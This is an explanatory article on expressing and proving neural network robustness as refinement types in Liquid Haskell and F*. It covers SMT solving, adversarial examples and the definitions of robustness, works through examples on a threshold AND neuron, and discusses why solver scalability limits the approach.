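# Refinement types for verifying neural networks in Liquid Haskell and F*: how SMT solving limits scalability

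## Neural networks, adversarial examples and SMT solvers

Neural network verification automatically proves that a trained network has some property on every input in a given range, including untested inputs. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. Usually, an engineer exports the trained network to one file, writes the property in another and runs a dedicated verifier on the pair. Refinement types instead let a programmer attach a logical condition to an ordinary type, as in "real numbers greater than zero", and a type checker then has to prove that the program respects it. Liquid Haskell and F*, two programming languages with such types, use an SMT solver for these proofs, a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula of logic and arithmetic true.

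### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Its smallest part, the neuron, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to z to produce its output. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard feed-forward network as layers of such neurons, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next and nothing flows backwards. The network is therefore a chain of functions, φ_L(…φ₂(φ₁(x))), with one φ per layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which are constants afterwards, so the trained network is a long but fixed formula.

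Without nonlinear activation functions, a network with many layers could not compute anything that a single layer couldn't. For example, if one neuron computes z = 2x + 1 and the next computes 3z + 4, the two together compute 6x + 7, which a single neuron could compute.

The oldest activation function is the threshold function, which returns 1 if its input z is at least 0 and returns 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and 0 if not. A neuron that computes 2x + 1 and then applies ReLU outputs 7 when x is 3, and 0 when x is −2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Softmax works on a whole layer at once, replacing each score zᵢ with e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These numbers are positive and sum to 1,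 so a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) can present them as probabilities and predict the class with the largest one. Sigmoid and softmax are much harder for an SMT solver to handle than threshold and ReLU, because they contain exponentials rather than consisting of straight pieces.

The example from here on is a network with a single threshold neuron that computes logical AND. With the weights that Komendantskaya and colleagues suggest, it outputs 1 if −0.9 + 0.5a + 0.5b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. It gives the correct output for all four Boolean inputs.

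| a | b | −0.9 + 0.5a + 0.5b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

This neuron has three constants. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, count the constants in a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network is small by the standards of machine learning, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, but it has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 constants.

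### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate image classifiers fail on inputs that look ordinary. They took an image x, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser that balances the size of r against the network's error on the target label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. They called these inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later described the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

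It matters that the changes are made intentionally, because random noise caused far fewer errors in the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of unseen ones. Intentional changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as much distortion, left the error rate on the same images at 0%, and noise of size 0.3 raised it only to 5%. Testing the network with random noise would therefore not have revealed its vulnerability to intentional changes.

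A weighted sum helps explain how this can happen. If each input shifts by a small amount e, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every term increases and the sum rises by e times the total of the weights' absolute values. For the AND neuron and a shift of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. For a neuron with 784 inputs and weights of the same size, it would be 39.2. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued along these lines that networks have this weakness mainly because they are nearly linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed it to their nonlinearity.

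Training on adversarial examples only partly protects a network against them. In their survey *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), who build verifiers and specification languages, still considered the problem unresolved more than a decade after its discovery.

### Why testing is not enough

The table above covers every possible input to the AND neuron if inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, but only four of infinitely many if they can be any real numbers. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, for example, the weighted sum is −0.05 and the output is 0. If 0.8 and 0.9 are treated as slightly noisy versions of 1, this output is wrong, and the table does not reveal the error.

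Whether it is a mistake depends on what the neuron is for, which is hard to answer for larger networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a correctly recognised cat; people train networks because they lack such definitions. They can, however, write down partial requirements, for example that a slight change in brightness should not change the predicted class. Such a requirement has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and it covers every input that meets the precondition. One test can show that the requirement is false, but no finite number of tests can show that it is true unless a further argument covers the untested inputs.

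Komendantskaya and colleagues trained a two-input neuron in Python for the AND task and obtained a bias of about −0.184 and weights of about 0.194 and 0.195. To check whether it outputs 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0.7 and 1.5, their program used the SMT solver Z3 to generate points in that region on a grid with steps of 0.05, then ran the neuron on each point. The grid in their code stops at 0.95, so it has only 36 points and leaves most of the region untested. They acknowledge that the method needs a separate pen-and-paper proof that the grid is adequate, and that such proofs will not scale to industrial use. The proof is easy for a single neuron. Both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest when both inputs are 0.7, where it is about 0.088 and still above zero. The same argument doesn't work for networks with hidden layers, because raising an input can raise some terms in later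 layers and lower others.

On the input (1, 0), the printed weights give about 0.010, which is above the threshold, so this neuron outputs 1 where AND requires 0. The requirement near (1, 1) still holds, but a proof of it establishes only that property, not that the neuron computes AND correctly.

### What an SMT solver decides

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, and the "theory" fixes what symbols such as + and < mean. The most important theory here is linear real arithmetic, whose formulas combine comparisons like x + 3y ≤ 10 using "and", "or" and "not". These formulas can add variables together and multiply them by constants, but cannot multiply variables by one another. According to *Arithmetic*, a page of Microsoft's guide to Z3, the variables stand for mathematical real numbers rather than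 the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use to run networks.

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines three results that a solver can return. "Sat" means that the solver has found values that make the formula true, which the user can ask to see. "Unsat" means that no such values exist. This is a much stronger result because it rules out infinitely many candidates at once, and some solvers can support it with a proof that another program can check. "Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for cvc5, another widely used solver, gives two common reasons: the solver's method may be incomplete for that kind of formula, or the solver may have run out of time or some other resource.

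An SMT solver checks whether at least one set of values satisfies a formula, but verification requires a property to hold for all values. A formula is true for all values exactly when its negation is true for none, so one proves a universal claim by giving the solver its negation and getting the answer "unsat". For a network f with precondition P and postcondition Q, the claim is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. The solver therefore looks for a counterexample, which is an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q.

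The AND neuron supplies a case with one variable. Fix b at 1, so that the weighted sum becomes −0.4 + 0.5a, and take the claim that the neuron outputs 1 for every a of at least 0.9. The negation is

a ≥ 0.9 and −0.4 + 0.5a < 0

The second condition simplifies to a < 0.8. No number is both at least 0.9 and below 0.8, so the solver returns "unsat", which proves the claim for every real a from 0.9 upwards without a grid of test points. If the claim starts from 0.7 instead, the negation becomes a ≥ 0.7 and a < 0.8, which is satisfiable. The solver might return the counterexample a = 0.75, where the sum is −0.025 and the neuron outputs 0. If the solver had returned "unknown", or was still running when the programmer gave up, the claim would have been neither proved nor refuted.

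### Liquid Haskell, F* and the problem of size

In the Python experiment, the solver generated points without access to the neuron. Separate Python code converted the points to floating-point numbers and ran the neuron on them. Komendantskaya and colleagues show that changing the number of decimal places in that conversion was enough to crash the program. A language whose type checker calls the solver can avoid these separate steps, because the network's definition becomes part of the formula.

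Liquid Haskell adds refinement types to the functional language Haskell. The programmer writes the code and its specification together, and the tool then runs without further guidance until verification succeeds or fails, a style that *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) calls "auto-active". F*, a functional language from Microsoft, combines the automation of Z3 with dependent types, which can mention values. F* can translate verified programs into more common languages such as C and OCaml. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) explains that both tools read type annotations as constraints and use them to generate verification conditions, which are formulas that must be true for the program to have its declared type.

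Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, applied this in two libraries, StarChild for F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. A user could state in a type that a network is robust and leave the proof to F*, without changing how the code represents the network or learning anything about SMT solvers. They judged that the approach could greatly reduce the burden of verification, but in the same abstract they reported that SMT solvers "do not scale to the sizes required for neural network verification". In their talk that year, Komendantskaya and colleagues said that the digit classifier with 101,770 constants would, as a formula, overwhelm any SMT solver. They based this judgement on the size of the formula, in which each of the 784 inputs would occur at least 1,280 times, and gave no running times.

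These statements attribute the scalability limit to the solver, which may be right, but the formula it receives could also be a cause. The refinement type determines what must be proved, and the type checker's translation determines how long and repetitive the formula is. Proving robustness may also be hard for any method, in which case a better solver would raise the limit only a little. The 2020 result does not distinguish between these causes, which call for different remedies.

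## What a refinement type is

Before a solver can prove anything about a network, a programmer has to write the claim as a type. An ordinary type such as Int admits every whole number, including zero and the negative ones. A refinement type admits only some of them. Its general form is

{x : T | p}

where T is an ordinary type, x is a name for the value, and p is the predicate, a logical condition that can mention x. The type contains exactly the values of T that make p true, so {x : Int | x > 0} contains 1, 2, 3 and so on. Liquid Haskell spells this type {v:Int | v > 0} and F* spells it x:int{x > 0}. F*'s *Getting off the ground*, a chapter of the language's online book, also defines the even numbers, x:int{x % 2 = 0}, and a type with no values at all, x:int{false}. One value usually has many types. The number 6, for instance, is an integer, a positive integer and an even integer.

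The idea of refinement types is older than Liquid Haskell and F*. In their tutorial *Refinement Types*, Jhala and Vazou (2020) trace it to 1976, when Cartwright attached logical constraints to data types in LISP. Freeman and Pfenning introduced the name in 1991.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Refinements become more useful on functions. In the type

x:{x : T | p} → {y : U | q}

the predicate p on the argument is a precondition, which every caller has to meet. The predicate q on the result is a postcondition, which the function has to guarantee and on which callers can then rely. Integer division in F*, for example, takes a divisor of type int{divisor <> 0}. A program that divides by b passes the type checker only if the checker can prove that b is not zero.

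The postcondition can mention the argument, so one function can have several correct types of different precision. For a function that adds 1 to x, *Getting off the ground* lists types that guarantee only an integer result, a result greater than x, or a result of exactly x + 1. The weakest type can rule out very few errors. For example, a function that returns the larger of two integers x and y has the ordinary type int → int → int, but so does a function that always returns 0. A refined type can require a result z with z ≥ x, z ≥ y, and either z = x or z = y, which only the correct maximum satisfies.

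### From a type to a verification condition

A type checker compares types by subtyping. For refinements of the same ordinary type, the rule is:

{x : T | p} is a subtype of {x : T | q} if p implies q for every x of type T.

A program can use a value of the subtype wherever it needs the supertype. The positive integers are a subtype of the non-negative ones because x > 0 implies x ≥ 0 for every integer. The reverse implication fails at x = 0. One function can replace another if it accepts at least the same arguments and its postcondition is at least as strong. For example, a function that adds 1 to any integer can be used wherever a program needs a function from non-negative integers to non-negative integers.

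The following function, a variant of one that Jhala and Vazou use, takes a non-negative integer and should return a positive one:

inc : x:{x : Int | x ≥ 0} → {v : Int | v > 0}

inc x = let one = 1 in x + one

The checker goes through it in four steps.

1. It assumes the precondition, x ≥ 0.
2. It gives the constant 1 the most precise type possible, {v : Int | v = 1}, and so records that one = 1.
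3. It looks up the built-in type of addition, whose postcondition is that the result equals the sum of the arguments. The body x + one therefore has the type {v : Int | v = x + one}.
4. It compares this type with the declared result type, {v : Int | v > 0}. The first has to be a subtype of the second, given the facts from the earlier steps.

The subtyping rule turns the last step into a formula:

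for all integers x, one and v, if x ≥ 0 and one = 1 and v = x + one, then v > 0

This is the verification condition of inc. To prove it, the solver checks whether any integers satisfy its negation, which is x ≥ 0, one = 1, v = x + one and v ≤ 0. Substituting gives x + 1 ≤ 0, so x would have to be at most −1, which contradicts x ≥ 0. The solver therefore returns "unsat", which means inc has its declared type. Without the precondition x ≥ 0, x = −1 and v = 0 would be a counterexample.

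The proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. On a machine with fixed-width integers, adding 1 to the largest integer can wrap around to a negative number. Jhala and Vazou treat the types of built-in operations as assumptions and let the language designer choose types that match the machine.

Each branch of an "if" in a program adds one implication that the checker has to prove. For the maximum function, the checker has to prove the postcondition once assuming x ≥ y and z = x, and once assuming x < y and z = y.

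Function calls work differently, because the checker uses only the type of the called function, not its body. Suppose another function takes a positive integer y and returns inc(y − 1). The checker must first show that y − 1 meets the precondition of inc, so y > 0 must imply y − 1 ≥ 0. This is true for integers but not for real numbers, for example when y = 0.5. The checker can then assume the postcondition of inc, so the result is positive. If the programmer had declared the result of inc as a plain Int, the checker could not prove that the result is positive, even though the code would be the same and still correct. Checking each function separately keeps the formulas small, but it works only if the functions' types carry enough information.

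### Run-time assertions and dependent types

Many languages let programmers write assertions, which are conditions that a program tests when it reaches them. Such a test covers only the values that occur in that run. F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* describes a stronger kind of assertion, written with the same keyword, that must be proved before the program runs. Given assert (x * x >= 0) for an arbitrary integer x, F* uses Z3 to prove the condition, and the compiled program does not contain the assertion. With > in place of >=, F* rejects the program because the condition is false for x = 0. A run-time assertion would catch this mistake only when a run used 0.

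If the postcondition of inc is v > x, its type is already dependent in a weak sense, because the result type mentions the argument. In a language with full dependent types, a value can determine the whole type, so a function can return a Boolean for even numbers and text for odd ones. In such languages, including Coq, Lean and Agda, the programmer traditionally builds a proof as part of the program. With refinement types, the solver does that work. When F* checks that 17 belongs to the type of non-negative integers, it sends the condition 17 ≥ 0 to Z3 and constructs no proof of its own. This saves effort, but the user has to trust both Z3 and F*'s translation into Z3's input language.

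### What tensor sizes leave out

Machine learning programmers often use both kinds of type to check sizes. The data in a network are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions, and many programming errors come from combining tensors whose dimensions don't match. "A Capsule Summary of F*" defines a type for lists of a fixed length, so that joining a list of length n to one of length m gives a list of length n + m. Similarly, a programmer could define a type for layers with 2 inputs and 1 output.

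The AND neuron, with weights 0.5 and 0.5 and bias −0.9, has this type. Changing the bias to −0.4 makes the neuron compute OR but doesn't change its type. A neuron whose weights are both 0 also has this type. The type requires the layer to have exactly two weights but doesn't restrict their values.

*Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) took size checking much further by attaching refinement types to more than 70 kinds of network operation. The predicates constrain tensor shapes and hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. A convolution, for example, slides a small window, the kernel, across an image. If the image is 7 × 7 pixels and the kernel 15 × 15, with no padding and a step of one pixel, the output height would be 7 − 15 + 1 = −7. The refinement type requires a positive height, so Refty reports an error before training starts.

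To use Refty, a developer supplies a network's structure and a range for each hyperparameter. Refty then goes through the network operation by operation and collects the predicates for Z3. Gao and colleagues tested it on five well-known models in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main frameworks for neural networks. They compared its results with what happened when they ran the training programs on one batch of data, and found that Refty missed no errors and raised no false alarms.

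Z3 solved these queries quickly. For Inception-V3, an image classifier with millions of weights, the formula had 920 symbols and 1,788 constraints, and solving it took an average of 0.18 seconds for each combination of hyperparameters. With 12 parallel threads, Refty checked 13,122 combinations in about 200 seconds. Komendantskaya and colleagues expected a far smaller digit classifier to be too large for any SMT solver. Refty can handle larger networks because its formulas describe a tensor by its shape, format and element type and leave out the numbers inside it, so a large network need not produce a large formula. The formula must include the weights only when the property depends on what the network computes, as robustness does. Gao and colleagues say that the F* and Liquid Haskell libraries for robustness address a different problem from Refty's.

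Refty's predicates were written by hand, and Z3 cannot detect when one of them is wrong. For example, the Refty paper's printed type for matrix multiplication gives the product as many columns as the second matrix has rows, whereas the accompanying text correctly gives it as many columns as the second matrix.

### Liquid Haskell and F* compared

Liquid Haskell programmers write ordinary Haskell and put refinement types in specially marked comments. A compiler plugin checks these types and infers many intermediate predicates, so programmers can leave them out. F* is a separate language, and refinements are one feature of its much larger type system.

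The main difference for automatic proof is in the predicates. In *Simple Refinement Types*, a presentation by UCSD Progsys, the group behind Liquid Haskell, predicates are formulas of linear arithmetic. They can also contain uninterpreted functions, which are symbols such as "length" whose only assumed property is that equal arguments give equal results. They cannot contain "for all" or "there exists". Formulas within these limits are decidable, which means that some algorithm always reaches the right answer. Jhala and Vazou chose the same restriction for their tutorial because they did not want a particular solver's heuristics to determine whether a program is well typed. However, deciding a formula can still take too long to be practical.

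F* accepts a much wider range of formulas. For instance, a programmer can state that for all natural numbers x and y, if y divides x without remainder, then there is a natural number z with x = z × y. No algorithm can decide every formula in this range, so type checking in F* is undecidable. In practice, the checker sometimes runs out of time and rejects a correct program.

In exchange, F* can express far more. Its types can track effects, which are things a function does besides returning a result, such as changing memory or raising an exception. Users can also prove claims without Z3, either by having a built-in interpreter compute a result, such as that 2¹² is 4096, or by writing tactics, which are small programs that build a proof step by step. Liquid Haskell has no tactics, but its users can write lemmas as ordinary functions and call them where the solver would fail without them. Both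 languages need an extra mechanism for recursive functions. Liquid Haskell can copy the function's definition into its type, and F* limits how often Z3 may expand the definition.

Liquid Haskell's narrower logic can still express the weighted sums in a robustness proof, because the weights of a trained network are constants and each sum is therefore linear. The extra power of F* is most useful when automatic proof fails and a person has to help with the proof.

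### When a check fails

F* rejects a program that declares x + 1 to be a natural number for every integer x, and reports that "The SMT solver could not prove the query". The claim is false, as x = −2 shows, but the message would be equally accurate for a true claim that Z3, F*'s SMT solver, could not prove. In an example from the F* chapter on Z3, the proof that the factorial of 1 is 1 fails if the user allows Z3 to expand the definition of factorial only once. The chapter also warns that a small change to a query can alter Z3's search so that it misses a proof it found before. *SMT solving and automation*, from the guide to Verus, another verifier that relies on Z3, likewise states that "Sometimes an assertion will fail even though it's true".

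A correct program can also fail the check because its types are too weak. Jhala and Vazou give the example of a function that joins two lists. Neither list contains duplicates and the two share no elements, so the joined list has no duplicates either. The function calls itself to join everything after the first element, then puts the first element back at the front. Its type guarantees only that the recursive call returns a list without duplicates, and such a list could contain the first element, so the checker rejects the function. A faster solver would not help, because the verification condition is false. The programmer has to strengthen the type, for example by adding that the joined list contains only elements of the two original lists.

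A proof of robustness can fail because the network has an adversarial example, because a type has lost information that the proof needs, or because the solver gave up. Only the last of these is a problem of scale. If running the program on a concrete counterexample confirms the violation, the network does have an adversarial example.

### A case study from 2025

In *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, Domínguez and Spiwack (2025) applied Liquid Haskell to a routine compiler problem, the handling of variable names. For example, if a function ignores its argument x and returns y, a compiler that simply replaces y with x produces a function that returns its own argument. The compiler has to rename the argument before making the replacement.

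One paper defines a refinement type for expressions whose free variables, the ones defined outside the expression, all belong to a given set. It uses this type to specify a substitution function, and Liquid Haskell verified the existing code without changes. The verification relied on some assumptions, for example that the function for generating a new name returns an unused one. Liquid Haskell accepts such assumptions without proof, so a wrong one could let it accept a faulty program.

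Then they deliberately introduced a bug into the function by leaving out the renaming. The program made the mistake described above, but Liquid Haskell reported no error because the type required only that the result's free variables be in the permitted set, and they still were. Domínguez and Spiwack fixed this by hiding the set of names behind an interface that forces the programmer to rename, a technique that needs no solver.

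Their second program, which solves logical equations, was harder to verify. It needed more lemmas, one of which an AI code-completion tool largely wrote, and an extension of Liquid Haskell for reasoning about tables of keys and values. When they removed a necessary lemma, Liquid Haskell reported that an inferred type "is not a subtype of the required type", followed by a long list of known facts. They could work out the missing lemma from this message after removing the irrelevant parts. However, they note that users generally have to determine for themselves whether a goal is provable and what the proof is missing. They also encountered 18 bugs, most of them apparently in Liquid Haskell rather than in the solver. One bug forced them to assume the type of an important function instead of checking it. They concluded that the tools are not yet ready for widespread use.

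Their timings show that a check in Liquid Haskell can be slow without the solver being the main cause. For the second program, the solver took 11 seconds of a 3-minute check. For the two versions of the substitution program, it took 0.03 of 1.5 seconds and 0.04 of 4 seconds. Liquid Haskell spent the remaining time on its own processing and on exchanging data with the solver, and Domínguez and Spiwack believe that better engineering could remove much of this overhead. These queries concerned sets and tables of names, with hardly any arithmetic, so the solver's share could be much larger for a neural network.

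## Robustness written as a refinement type

A robustness type needs a precondition that picks out the inputs close to a known sample, and a postcondition that limits what the network may return for them. The close inputs form the epsilon-ball. For a sample x̂, a radius ε and a network with n inputs, it is the type

{x : ℝⁿ | ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}

where ℝⁿ contains all lists of n real numbers and ‖x − x̂‖ is the distance between x and the sample. As Komendantskaya and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the usual definition of an epsilon-ball already has the syntax of a refinement type. If every input in the ball must get the sample's class c, a network f with m outputs has the type

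f : {x : ℝⁿ | ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε} → {y : ℝᵐ | class(y) = c}

where class(y) is the position of the largest score in y. If the output itself may change by at most δ, the type is

f : {x : ℝⁿ | ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε} → {y : ℝᵐ | ‖y − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ}

The sample, its class and its output f(x̂) are constants that the programmer supplies, so each type covers a single ball. A collection of 10,000 images needs 10,000 such types, or one type that takes the sample as an extra argument. The function f has the type only if the postcondition holds for every x in the ball. The function type therefore expresses "for all" implicitly, so Liquid Haskell can state robustness even though its predicates cannot contain "for all".

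### Choosing a distance

The types above don't specify how to measure distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The distance from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) is 0.1 in L∞, about 0.141 in L2 and 0.2 in L1. The gap grows with the number of inputs. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in L∞, but 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1.

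Most work on robustness uses the L∞ norm. L∞ balls are squares in two dimensions and cubes in three, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) calls them ε-cubes in any dimension. They suit an SMT solver because the predicate separates into two linear comparisons per input, x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ and xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε. An L2 ball requires the sum of the squares (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² to be at most ε², and squaring variables is outside linear real arithmetic. Komendantskaya and colleagues wrote their general type with the L2 norm, but their F* code bounds each input separately, which gives an L∞ ball.

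For a single neuron, one can calculate the largest safe ε exactly in each norm. Within an L∞ ball, the weighted sum can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this inequality to construct larger networks with guaranteed robustness, as test cases for verifiers. In L2, ε is multiplied instead by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and in L1 by the largest absolute weight. The AND neuron has a weighted sum of 0.1 at (1, 1), so the sum can safely fall by 0.1. Its largest safe ε is therefore 0.1/1 = 0.1 in L∞, 0.1/0.707 ≈ 0.141 in L2 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in L1. Because ε depends on the norm, a reported value is hard to interpret unless the norm is given. The examples below use L∞.

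### Same class or nearly the same output

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compared four definitions of robustness that researchers had been using, often without stating them. All four share the precondition that the input lies in the epsilon-ball, but their postconditions differ.

| Definition | Condition for every x in the ball |
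|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has a score above a fixed value η, such as 0.52 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no input in the ball is further than ε from the sample. The converse fails. At (0.9, 0.9) the AND neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0 and its output is 1, but lowering both inputs by any t > 0 makes the output 0. This changes the output by 1 over a distance of t, so no constant L is large enough for every t. Standard robustness with δ = 1 still holds there, since the output never changes by more than 1.

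Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, because only one class can then score above η. At a lower η, a second class could score higher than the correct one.

Neither classification robustness nor standard robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurry digit that a network considers a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the network answers 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has barely changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the class stays the same, but standard robustness fails for any δ below 0.4. On clear images, where the top score leads by more than 2δ, standard robustness does guarantee that the class stays the same, because each score can change by at most δ.

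The digit classifier type in the 2020 talk by Komendantskaya and colleagues requires every input within 0.01 of a sample to produce scores within 0.1 of the sample's scores. The sample's top score is 0.998, so the class cannot change. On one slide, however, the limit is 1.0. Softmax scores always lie between 0 and 1, so if the limit applies to each score separately, every softmax network satisfies this version, including one with random weights.

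Casadio and colleagues also measured how much the choice of definition matters in practice. They trained small networks with 30 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise clothing in the 28 × 28 pixel images of Fashion MNIST. One network was trained normally, and each of the others was trained with an extra penalty for violating one of the definitions. Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, then checked the ball with ε = 0.1 around each of 200 test images. The network trained with the Lipschitz penalty satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images, classification robustness on 34% and Lipschitz robustness on none. For the normally trained network, the figures were 0.5%, 1.5% and 0%.

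The settings explain part of this spread. The scores ran from −100 to 100 and δ was 10, so two scores less than 20 apart could swap order without violating standard robustness. The Lipschitz test used L = 10, which allows a change of at most 1 even at the edge of the ball, so it was at least ten times as strict as the standard test. Casadio and colleagues also say Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the solver's limits.

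They advise against classification robustness because its requirements can contradict each other. With ε = 0.5, for example, the balls around (1, 1) and (1, 0) both contain the point (1, 0.5). For AND, the output must be 1 throughout the first ball and 0 throughout the second, so no function has both types. Standard robustness avoids the contradiction if δ is large enough for the output to change gradually between the samples.

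Most researchers still use the class-based definition, though they disagree about which class to compare with. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the correct label, so a network that misclassifies the sample cannot be robust there. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the network's own prediction on the sample, so a network that classifies a cat as a dog throughout the ball counts as robust. As refinement types, the two definitions differ only in the constant c.

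Networks that control machines often output quantities rather than classes, so the natural robustness property limits how much the output can change. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks such a limit within a ball of radius ε around each training point, but sets it to L/ε, which grows as the ball shrinks. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this permits a change of 100, whereas δ = εL permits only 1. A verifier checks only the formula it receives, so the user has to notice when that formula is weaker than intended.

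### The AND neuron in F*

The F* library StarChild represents the AND neuron as a value called model. Its type, network 2 1 1, records two inputs, one output and one layer. The robustness claim from the 2020 talk, slightly simplified and with the inputs renamed a and b, is:

```
let epsilon = 0.1R
let truthy v = 1.0R - epsilon <= v && v <= 1.0R + epsilon

val verify : a:real{truthy a} -> b:real{truthy b}
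             -> y:vector real 1{y == [1.0R]}
let verify a b = run model [a; b]
```

The letter R marks a real number. The predicate truthy holds for numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, so requiring it of both inputs restricts them to the L∞ ball around (1, 1). The result is a list of one real number, which must equal 1. The function verify only runs the network and gives the programmer a place to attach the refined type. F* accepts the definition if Z3 can prove that the neuron outputs 1 for every pair of inputs in the ball.

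*StarChild*'s README makes such claims as assertions instead, with an explicit "for all" over both inputs. F* can also refine the type of the networks themselves. The type

{f : network 2 1 1 | for all truthy a and b, run f [a; b] = [1]}

contains only the networks that are robust near (1, 1). Kokke and colleagues had this in mind when they gave "neural networks which are robust against adversarial attacks" as an example of a refinement. All of these forms express the same condition on a given network.

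The choice of 0.1 for epsilon is the largest that works. Both weights are positive, so the weighted sum is smallest when both inputs are as low as possible, at 1 − ε:

−0.9 + 0.5(1 − ε) + 0.5(1 − ε) = 0.1 − ε

The neuron outputs 1 if this is at least 0, so ε can be at most 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the lowest corner (0.9, 0.9) gives exactly 0, which the threshold function still maps to 1. At ε = 0.11, the input (0.89, 0.89) gives −0.9 + 0.445 + 0.445 = −0.01, so the neuron outputs 0. The type is therefore false, and F* could not accept it with any solver.

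A complete specification of a robust AND gate needs a type for each of the four Boolean inputs. The three inputs other than (1, 1) require the output 0, so the worst point in the ball around each is the one with the largest weighted sum.

| Sample | Required output | Worst input in the ball | Weighted sum there | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1 − ε, 1 − ε) | 0.1 − ε | ε ≤ 0.1 |
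| (1, 0) | 0 | (1 + ε, ε) | −0.4 + ε | ε < 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (ε, 1 + ε) | −0.4 + ε | ε < 0.4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (ε, ε) | −0.9 + ε | ε < 0.9 |

The neuron is least robust near (1, 1) because its boundary between 0 and 1 lies close to that corner. Changing the bias to −0.75 would move the boundary away and make all four types true for any ε below 0.25. No single threshold neuron can allow a larger ε, because the ball around (1, 1) would come too close to the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). StarChild's README uses an ε of 0.24 for its AND neuron, which has a sigmoid activation.

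### The AND neuron in Liquid Haskell

The README of Lazuli, the Liquid Haskell library, builds the epsilon-ball into named types. Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli* page, on a site that indexes open-source software, reproduces it. With one correction and the inputs again renamed, the claim for (1, 1) is:

```
{-@ type TRUE   = {v:Bool | v == True} @-}
{-@ type Truthy = {v:R | 0.9 <= v && v <= 1.1} @-}
{-@ type Falsy  = {v:R | -0.1 <= v && v <= 0.1} @-}

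{-@ test5 :: Truthy -> Truthy -> TRUE @-}
test5 a b = runNetwork model (2 :> [a,b]) == (1 :> [1])
```

The function test5 runs the network and returns a Boolean for whether the output equals 1. The type TRUE has only one value, True, so test5 has its declared type only if the comparison succeeds for all Truthy inputs. The F* version is equivalent but puts the condition on the network's output rather than on the result of a comparison. Three other tests replace one or both Truthy arguments with Falsy and compare the output with 0.

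The correction concerns the predicates of Truthy and Falsy. In the README, they limit a variable x, as in 0.9 <= x, although the type calls its value v. x has no meaning there, so the printed predicates do not restrict v.

According to both READMEs, robustness is hard to define in general, but for this gate it means that AND still works when each input is slightly off. This requires the correct output around all four samples, which is a much stronger condition than stability around one of them.

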